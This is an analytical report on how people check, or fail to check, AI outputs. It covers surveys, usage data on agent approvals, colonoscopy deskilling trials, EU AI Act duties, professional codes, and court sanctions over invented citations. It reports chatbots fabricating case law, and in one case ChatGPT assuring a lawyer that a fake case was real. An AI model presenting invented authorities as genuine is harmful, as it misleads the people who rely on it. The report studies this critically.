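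Another problem is that researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. Suppose two people know equally little about AI and both get 13 of the 20 logic questions right. One rates herself generously on everything, so she gives herself 6 out of 7 for AI knowledge and estimates her score at 17. The other is more modest, giving himself 4 out of 7 and estimating 14. Among people like these, higher self-rated literacy goes with greater overestimation, even though they all know the same amount about AI. However, rating oneself generously would not explain why someone is worse at telling which of their answers were right.

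The French school study is another reason to distrust such ratings. The workshop changed pupils' behaviour more clearly than it changed their self-assessments, and the self-assessments did not predict that behaviour.

An experiment that teaches people about AI avoids self-selection. The protocol for the programming study cites a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues, in which people who read instructions about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more decisions to it. The AI improved participants' performance on average, so delegating more was probably sensible. The lesson increased reliance, whereas the programmers who already had high AI literacy relied on the AI less. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses became more likely to reject its answers. The effect of a lesson may therefore depend on whether it emphasises the system's strengths or weaknesses, and a correlation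 between existing literacy and reliance cannot predict that effect.

### What workers say they do

The technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 2,000 British workers in 2026. Only 24% said they verified AI's answers. 16% had received training for their own role, and 35% had received no training. O'Reilly sells training, so it benefits from publicising a shortage of it, though this does not make the figures wrong.

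These percentages don't show whether people fail to check answers because they lack training. If 60% of workers with role-specific training verified answers and 17% of the others did, the overall figure would be 24%. It would also be 24% if both groups verified answers at that rate, in which case training made no difference. Even a large gap between the groups could have another cause, since an insurer that pays for training may also give its staff more time for each case or punish mistakes more severely.

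Another commercial survey suggests that people check AI too much, whereas the survey by a company that sells training found that they check too little. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that British employees spend almost as long checking AI as using it, and that large businesses could be losing £29 billion a year in unrealised value. UnlikelyAI commissioned the survey of 1,000 business decision-makers. Like the training company, it has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes its AI as more trustworthy than ordinary language models and so less in need of checking.

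Both could be right, because the surveys asked different people about different things. If a quarter of staff check carefully and the rest hardly check at all, the total time spent checking can still be large. Managers may also notice the hours checking takes more easily than the errors it prevents.

Universities have less to gain from a particular answer. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, covers the public, young people, employers and 1,000 university students. The polling company Opinium surveyed the students in April. According to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026), the vast majority of the students had found problems with AI-generated work, but fewer than half said they regularly checked it.

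This suggests that seeing AI errors in everyday life is not enough to make people check regularly, although a single early failure made the Berlin students check more. Those students could check a diagnosis with a few clicks, but a university student who finds an invented reference may decide that checking every reference is too much work. The student may also start checking references but not arithmetic. Some students may check only work that counts towards their degree, and reasonably answer that they don't check regularly.

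The kind of training also matters. IT Brief UK's *UK tech workers demand better AI training from employers* (2026) describes a survey by the recruitment company La Fosse, which found that 92% of British technology workers used AI every day and 58% had received formal training. Many considered that training too basic for their roles, and only 23% said they needed training in the fundamentals. People may overestimate how well they know the fundamentals, but their complaint fits the evidence from trials with doctors that knowledge of the task matters a lot.

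Employers may struggle to keep such training current. In Henley's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed*, 61% of 2,900 full-time British workers felt overwhelmed by the pace of AI development, so a new course with every model update would probably not help them.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used AI. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own ability reported more. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want the first result.

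Trust in AI may make people think less, but the type of task could produce the same correlation. Someone who uses a chatbot to correct commas has good reason to be confident in it and little need for critical thought, while someone who uses it to interpret a contract should be less confident and has more to think about. The workers also rated their own thinking, and people who overlook an error may still remember reading the output carefully.

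Surveys would be better if researchers asked people about a particular event rather than whether they verify AI's answers. Researchers could ask what people last used AI for, whether they opened any source before using the result, and how long that took. They would also ask the same people what training they had received, and compare people with similar jobs.

### What usage records show

AI companies can see what users type, so they do not have to rely on users' memories. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyses 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used another of its models to record whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact.

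In about one in eight conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an app. Users gave more direction in these conversations but questioned the results less, as this table shows.

| Behaviour | Conversations with artifacts compared with others |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | 14.7 points more common |
| Specifying a format | 14.5 points more common |
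| Giving examples | 13.4 points more common |
| Identifying missing context | 5.2 points less common |
| Checking facts | 3.7 points less common |
| Asking the model to explain its reasoning | 3.1 points less common |

Anthropic suggests that a polished document may look finished and so discourage questions. This would be worrying, because neat formatting is no evidence that the content is right. But Anthropic also suggests that people may ask fewer questions because accuracy matters less in the design of a web page than in a legal analysis, or because they test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. Another possibility, based on the table, is that users who explain their goal and give examples at the start have less to point out later, because they leave less context for the model to miss.

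The report also finds that users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they built on earlier answers. Anthropic therefore advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. The correlation only weakly supports this advice, because questioning an answer is one way of building on it, and longer conversations give people more chances to question answers. Anthropic also sells access to Claude, the chatbot it advises people to keep questioning. To check an important fact, users would often do better to look it up elsewhere.

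A more serious limitation for studying over-reliance is that the sample includes only conversations with several exchanges. It therefore leaves out people who ask one question and copy the answer into a report. Some of them may have checked the answer thoroughly in a textbook, but chat records would not show that. Anthropic acknowledges that 13 of the 24 behaviours in its full framework take place outside the chat, including considering the consequences of sharing AI-generated work.

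#### Approving and interrupting agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, so its user has to decide how closely to supervise it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. A summary of the same data on jc-aiwiki, a personal website, puts the share at over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

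The interruptions suggest that, with experience, some users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Approvals alone could make this change look like complacency. It could be an improvement, because users can approve commands without reading them.

However, experienced users may interrupt more only because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. If its errors rose from 5% of turns to 15% while interruptions rose from 5% to 9%, people would probably be catching a smaller share of the errors than before. The people who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who stop after ten. Many are presumably professional programmers who liked the product from the beginning.

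Convenience may also explain part of the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from Anthropic's report, notes that some users may be adjusting the default settings to suit a preference for greater independence as they learn what Claude can do. Anthropic says the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust." It has a commercial interest in that description, since an agent that needs permission for every action is less useful to its customers.

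Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) raises the possibility that people learn to use AI effectively through practice and experimentation. A programmer who has learned that an agent renames variables reliably but mishandles databases can approve the renaming without looking and check the database changes. To find out whether users do this, Anthropic would have to compare approvals on tasks where the agent usually succeeds with approvals on tasks where it often fails.

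### Whether regular use weakens the checker's skill

Practice with AI could also make people worse at checking it, if they stop practising the task themselves. This would matter because the more experienced radiologists and residents coped better with wrong advice. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. A doctor who relies on the marks may lose the ability to find growths that the software misses.

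The Polish study that Sánchez reviews found such a decline in experienced doctors' detection of adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the four centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some examination days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

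The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and because men are more likely to have adenomas, this should have raised detection rather than lowered it. The study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. If they were busier in the second period and hurried, the detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

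The consequences for patients are unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and in eight afterwards. These numbers show no sign of harm, but they are too small to rule it out.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The less experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. The experienced doctors did not improve significantly with AI.

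The table compares examinations done without AI before and after doctors had used it. An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found growths less often afterwards. The Polish study counted adenomas and the Norwegian trial counted larger growths of any type, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
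| Examinations | 1,443 | 2,120 | 1,154 |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| After using AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because of a change in who did the examinations, so the increase is weak evidence that they learned from the AI. The three doctors with the lowest rates before AI performed only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. The increase almost disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors.

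For experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate but allows a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because they measured skill at different points. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the AI, which did not improve their detection. If so, they were unlikely to lose skill by using it. The less experienced doctors were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

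Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. He and his Polish colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" in reply to letters about it, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Sánchez also considers the Polish result a signal that needs further testing.

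The reply also points out that lost skill could distort trials of AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a trial. During the trial, they find them in 30% with AI but only 22% without it, because they have come to depend on it. The trial would show a benefit of 8 percentage points, although AI had raised the doctors' original detection rate by only 2.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in examinations without AI, and suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths. Differences between the patients are a more plausible explanation, even though the letter describes the groups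 as well matched. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI, and software seems unlikely to distract doctors from half of all cancers.

Doctors who learn with AI from the start might never acquire the skill, but the little evidence available is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later had better results, but they compared only six doctors, using existing records.

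Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill is acceptable if doctors put the time to better use, such as examining hard-to-see parts of the bowel. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling sessions with the AI switched off to maintain unaided skill. Separate measurement takes few resources and would show a hospital whether it has a problem. Patients in sessions without AI lose whatever benefit it provides, and these studies do not test whether regular sessions of this kind preserve skill. Simulated examinations would let doctors practise without AI while avoiding that loss to patients.

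Applying any of these results directly to chatbots would be rash. Colonoscopy software performs one visual task, whereas a lawyer might use a chatbot to find cases, summarise them and draft the argument. The lawyer could lose some of those skills and keep others, depending on which parts she still does herself.

### Unchecked outputs and wrong outputs

An employer with a complete record of what staff checked would still not know how many errors they missed. Suppose an office produces 1,000 AI outputs in a month, and staff check 240 of them and find 12 errors, or 5%. With that same record, the number of errors in the other 760 could vary widely. If the checked outputs were typical, about 38 of the rest would also be wrong. If staff were good at choosing suspicious outputs, the error rate among the rest might be only 1%, or about 8 errors. But if they checked dates and sums because these were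 easy, and skipped answers that required reading a client's file, the rate could be 10%, or 76 errors.

A user who never interrupts an agent may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have made no mistakes.

To find out, the employer could audit a random sample of the unchecked outputs. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, but up to about 23 of the 760 outputs could still be wrong. To catch contextual errors, the auditor would need each client's file as well as the output.

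## Professional codes, legal duties and sanctions

Laws and professional codes oblige many people to check AI outputs, even if no one audits their work. Some of these rules bind only the person checking, while others also bind the organisation that assigns the task and decides how much training and time that person gets.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses one for work. If a bank buys a program that scores loan applicants, the bank is the deployer, and its loan officers check the scores. Someone who asks a chatbot for private advice has no duties under the Act.

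The EU amended the Act this year through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main change for training is to Article 4, which gives companies a duty on AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty and having the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy instead. The final law keeps the duty but weakens it.

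Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording of the AI literacy duty. Until July, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

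The change is smaller than it looks, because the old duty already required only a best effort. But that effort had a goal, and a regulator could ask whether a company's course was good enough to reach it. Under the new wording, a company can probably comply with a course that teaches staff little, provided it suits what they already know and how they use AI.

The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of AI's opportunities and risks. This too has little to do with judging outputs, since a loan officer could have all of these skills and knowledge and still not recognise a wrong score.

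*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that companies need no certificates, standard courses or AI officer. It recommends that they record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, and regularly evaluate whether it met its objectives. Its suggested programme starts with the basics of data and AI, then covers the systems the company uses, and introduces role-specific training only in the third stage. The trials with doctors suggest that a company with limited time should start with role-specific training, because knowledge of the task seems to matter more than general knowledge of AI.

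The Act sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 4, but member states can set their own penalties for any infringement. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, which describes the older wording, also mentions lawsuits by affected people. Training records will therefore matter most to many companies after something has gone wrong.

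#### People who oversee high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but cover only high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants or sort job applications. They do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically.

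Article 14's awareness requirement is weak. Most of the AutoCAMS students who received only a warning still overlooked the first missed alarm, and a provider might meet the requirement with an on-screen notice that has just as little effect. The article also does not mention under-reliance, so it does not discourage overseers from rejecting good outputs. The requirement that overseers understand the system's limits is more promising, since it could lead providers to tell them where errors cluster.

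When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply where national or EU law considers it disproportionate in areas such as policing or border control. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same lookalikes for a match.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank that forbids its loan officers to overrule the program's scores would therefore be in breach even if the officers noticed every error. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). The article does not define competence or require a test of it. A bank could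 test its officers by planting wrong scores among right ones, though relying on a course certificate would cost less.

### Duties of lawyers, doctors and accountants

Most chatbot use in offices and clinics falls outside the rules for high-risk systems. Professional codes cover much of it because they apply to a professional's work regardless of the tool used.

#### Law

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024) reports that lawyers' duties of competence and of candour to courts require them to review all outputs from these tools for accuracy. Under the opinion, managers must also set clear policies on AI and ensure that the firm's staff receive training.

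How thoroughly a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts does not have to read every contract herself if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is practical advice, but a small test can miss a substantial error rate. If she checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6%, or 60 contracts in 1,000. The test is also weak evidence of how well the tool summarises unusual clauses if none of the 50 contracts contained any.

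The ABA's opinions are advisory. State courts and bar authorities enforce their own versions of its model rules, and some courts have added new rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change this year to one state's court rules, which now require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but decided against it.

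#### Medicine

American state medical boards license and discipline doctors. In 2024, their national federation published guidance titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this guidance, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation needs a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

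This standard is better than an instruction to verify because it requires a reason that applies to the patient. A doctor who has to explain why this patient should start HIV drugs now is more likely to check the file and find the fungal infection. The standard also makes careless acceptance a fault even when the output is right.

But the guidance tells doctors to document their reasons when they depart from the AI's recommendation, while those who follow it need only be prepared to explain their decision. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer wrong values when each flag required extra typing. Requiring a note only from doctors who disagree with the AI could similarly discourage them from disagreeing. A hospital could avoid this by asking all doctors for one line of reasoning, whether or not they follow the recommendation.

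In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* (2024) requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence, whether or not they use AI. Regulators in both countries can restrict or remove a doctor's right to practise.

#### Accounting

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised its code in 2023 to deal with technology, and the changes took effect in December 2024. Before using the output of technology, an accountant must determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The factors to consider include whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, whether the inputs are appropriate, and whether the accountant can understand and explain the technology or has access to an expert who can. The code also names automation bias as one of the biases that can impair an accountant's judgement.

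The question about inputs can help catch contextual errors. Suppose an AI tool estimates how much of the money owed to a retailer will never be paid. The calculation is correct, but the retailer's largest customer went bankrupt last week and the tool's data end the month before. An accountant may find the problem by asking what went into the estimate, but not by only rechecking the sums.

The board that writes the code cannot punish anyone, but the national professional bodies and regulators that adopt it can discipline their members. A client may act before they do. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report was consulting work, not an audit, but the same kind of check would have caught the errors.

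| | Law | Medicine | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Review the accuracy of AI outputs | Respond appropriately to AI recommendations | Decide whether the output is fit for its purpose |
| Who bears it | The lawyer, with separate duties for managers | The doctor | The accountant |
| Adequate checking | Depends on the tool and task; lawyers must read the cases they cite | A rationale that fits the patient | Consider the tool's testing, inputs and limits |
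| After a breach | Costs, fines, loss of the case, suspension | Action by the licensing body, lawsuits | Discipline by the professional body or regulator |

None of these codes sets a standard for how many errors a professional must catch. They apply to the checking process instead, which is reasonable because even a careful checker misses some mistakes. Law has produced by far the most visible cases because anyone can look up a citation and a judge can punish the lawyer immediately. By contrast, a doctor's over-reliance on AI may leave no trace in the medical record.

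### Invented citations in court

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing cases it had invented. He had asked the chatbot whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. Because he could not practise in that court, a colleague signed the brief, but did not check it. In June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated authorities in the case.

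The leading English decision is *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the High Court heard together with a second case in 2025. In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister's arguments in a housing dispute cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI tools to write them, and the court did not accept her explanation. In the second case, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research.

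The court found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator instead, partly because questions remained about the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. The court also concluded that guidance on AI was not enough on its own, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it.

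Penalties since then have varied widely. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data and so benefits from concern about citations, analysed the American entries in Charlotin's database. Of the 587 entries that involved a lawyer, 158 listed a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, which includes an award of the other side's legal fees. Only 116 entries recorded a professional sanction.

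The penalty depends heavily on what lawyers do after someone notices the error. The Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and suggested that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. Courts have good reason to reward honesty, but this makes the size of a penalty a poor measure of how badly a lawyer checked the AI output.

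Some courts order lawyers to take a course. In May 2026, a judge in Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a brief, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on AI in legal practice. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already caught invented quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. He already knew that the chatbot had invented quotations in this document, so it is hard to see what three hours of teaching would add. Charlotin's other entries include orders for four and 12 hours of legal education.

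Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch. In a New York decision of April 2026, a lawyer swore that she usually checked every citation by hand. The judge replied that such a check would have exposed the fakes instantly, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The judge's count of fabrications left out real cases that the brief had completely mischaracterised. A lawyer who looks up every case without reading it would find the invented ones but miss these mischaracterisations.

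Software made for lawyers reduces the problem but does not remove it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, but Vaquill AI found 30 to 40 American entries that named a product sold to lawyers.

### One case from the first brief to the penalty

*Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in New York, shows that a client can lose a case because a lawyer fails to check citations. The defendant's lawyer said he found cases for a motion to dismiss through an internet search, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he never checked the citations himself.

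He filed the brief in June 2025. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist, and it attributed false quotations to other cases. Looking up ten of the 60 at random would have given him about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. The three rounds of AI review did not remove the fake cases, possibly because a model that generates a fake case is also likely to accept it in review.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain why she should not strike the motion. In his reply, he blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms" and referred to *Fahrenheit 451* and the libraries of Ashurbanipal. The reply contained another false citation, and the judge concluded that AI appeared to have written this document too. Days before the August hearing, he filed another brief with the same fault, as Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* recounts.

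In February 2026, the judge entered default judgment against the lawyer's client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. Because she was imposing sanctions on her own initiative, she had to find bad faith, not just carelessness. She found that the lawyer either knew his citations had no basis in law or consciously avoided finding out. She also held that he would have broken the rules even if his account were true, because he submitted cases without reading them. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the false citations.

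The default judgment punished the client for something only the lawyer could have prevented. A client can sue for malpractice, but that takes time and money, and the lawyer may be unable to pay. Such sanctions also require bad faith, which limits their use against ordinary over-reliance. A lawyer who looks up every case but reads too quickly to notice that one doesn't apply has probably not acted in bad faith, even though the client may be just as badly off.

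### Do sanctions deter people?

The number of known cases has roughly tripled since the end of 2025.

| Date | Decisions in Charlotin's database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | The Straits Times |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |

About 90% of the first 712 entries dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Of the latest total, 1,492 are American, and most of those involve people who represented themselves. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

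The number of decisions can rise even if sanctions work, because it depends on how many filings people write with AI, what share of those contain an invented citation, and what share of the fakes a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are meant to reduce the second factor, and the other two have probably grown. In this invented example, lawyers become twice as careful while the number of decisions rises more than sevenfold.

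| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 4% | 2% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 400 | 1,200 |
| Share of these that lead to a decision | 10% | 25% |
| Decisions | 40 | 300 |

Detection has probably improved. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, and a lawyer who reports a fake citation may recover fees, as in *Flycatcher*. The database is also crowd-sourced, so publicity brings in more entries. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that judges had stopped writing about a familiar problem or that AI models were inventing fewer cases.

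Delays also make the count harder to interpret. Eight months passed between the first brief in *Flycatcher* and the default judgment. Many decisions from early 2026 therefore concern briefs written before the heavier penalties of that winter.

Individual cases show that sanctions fail to deter some people. The *Flycatcher* lawyer repeated the offence while awaiting a hearing about it. In the *LiveVideo* litigation, also in New York, a plaintiff kept filing documents with signs of AI fabrication after the court had imposed financial penalties and restricted further filings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026). But these people are in the database because they were caught again, and it does not include lawyers who started checking their citations after reading about *Mata*.

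A researcher could get a better answer by looking up every citation in random samples of court filings from before and after a court introduces a new rule. Sampling similar courts without the rule over the same periods would help separate the rule's effect from changes in AI models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of filings with nonexistent citations, the researcher would need roughly 2,300 filings from each period, which is feasible with automated lookup. The study would measure only whether the citations exist, so it could not show whether lawyers had become better at judging what the cases mean.

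### Responsibility without control

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have read the cases, but many people who approve AI outputs have much less control over whether they can check them properly. Suppose an insurer gives a reviewer 120 AI-processed claims in an eight-hour day, or four minutes each. A proper check takes 12 minutes, so she can check only 40. If the AI gets one claim in 50 wrong, the 120 claims contain 2.4 errors on average. Even if she finds every error in the claims she checks, she will approve about 1.6 errors a day.

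David Woods, a psychologist who studies how people work with machines, called this kind of position a responsibility-authority double bind. The person is responsible for the outcome, but the machine or the employer determines it. The reviewer can miss her quota to check properly, or meet it and accept the blame for errors she had no time to find.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the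 panel had misled them.

Rules that require a human to approve every output can create the same problem. The insurer can cite its reviewer as proof of human oversight and then blame her for any errors. If the law punished only her, the insurer would have little reason to reduce her workload.

One remedy is to hold the organisation liable as well, which the law already allows. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over false citations. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes how the error got through. The partner drafted the text with ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review the brief. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but did not realise that it could invent case law, although another court had already sanctioned her for invalid citations from AI. The lead lawyer did not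 consider checking the cases part of his final review.

Fining both the partner and the firm makes sense here, because the partner could have looked up the case and the firm could have made someone responsible for checking citations before every filing. The firm had previously required approval from its leadership and IT department before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of the error, its policy required only that the lawyer who used AI review the output meticulously, which moved the burden from the firm to the individual. Lawyers at the firm, including this partner, had also published articles about the dangers of unverified AI.

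Other rules apply to the organisation. In *Ayinde*, an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to give overseers authority and support as well as training. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, goes further in its policy on AI. It wants an organisation to bear all the applicable liability if it requires doctors to use an AI system and this prevents them from reducing the risk of harm. The policy is not law, and the association has an interest in protecting its members, but it would put the responsibility on the party that decided to require the system.

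Courts can also take lack of time into account. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Sparing him seems fair, but if courts always excused last-minute reviewers, firms could avoid some penalties by sending drafts late. Signers can usually ask for more time or refuse to sign, although refusing is riskier for a junior employee than for a partner.

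Organisational liability also has a weakness, because a firm can respond by writing a policy, running a course and keeping the attendance list without giving anyone more time to check outputs. Courts and regulators should therefore ask how many outputs each person has to approve and how long a proper check takes. For the reviewer with 120 claims a day, the answers would show that the insurer was at fault, however carefully she worked.

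## Experiments on holding people accountable

Professional codes and court sanctions are based on the assumption that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly with flight simulators and other conventional automation. The participants usually expected to explain themselves to a researcher, who had little power to reward or punish them, so the experiments test a weaker form of accountability than professionals face.

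Accountability might help partly because people who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also happens among colleagues. Among the 39 students who had the automated monitor in Skitka's first study, those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the simulated flights, when students who had simply followed the monitor would have had reason to say that it let them off-load responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues similarly that the interface of a military system can act as a "moral buffer" between users and the people they harm.

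### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the main experiment in 2000. In a flight simulation, they made some people accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that the accountable people checked the automated aid more and made better decisions than people who were not accountable. Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors in the experiment. Skitka and colleagues decided who was accountable, so this is reasonable evidence that accountability caused the improvement.

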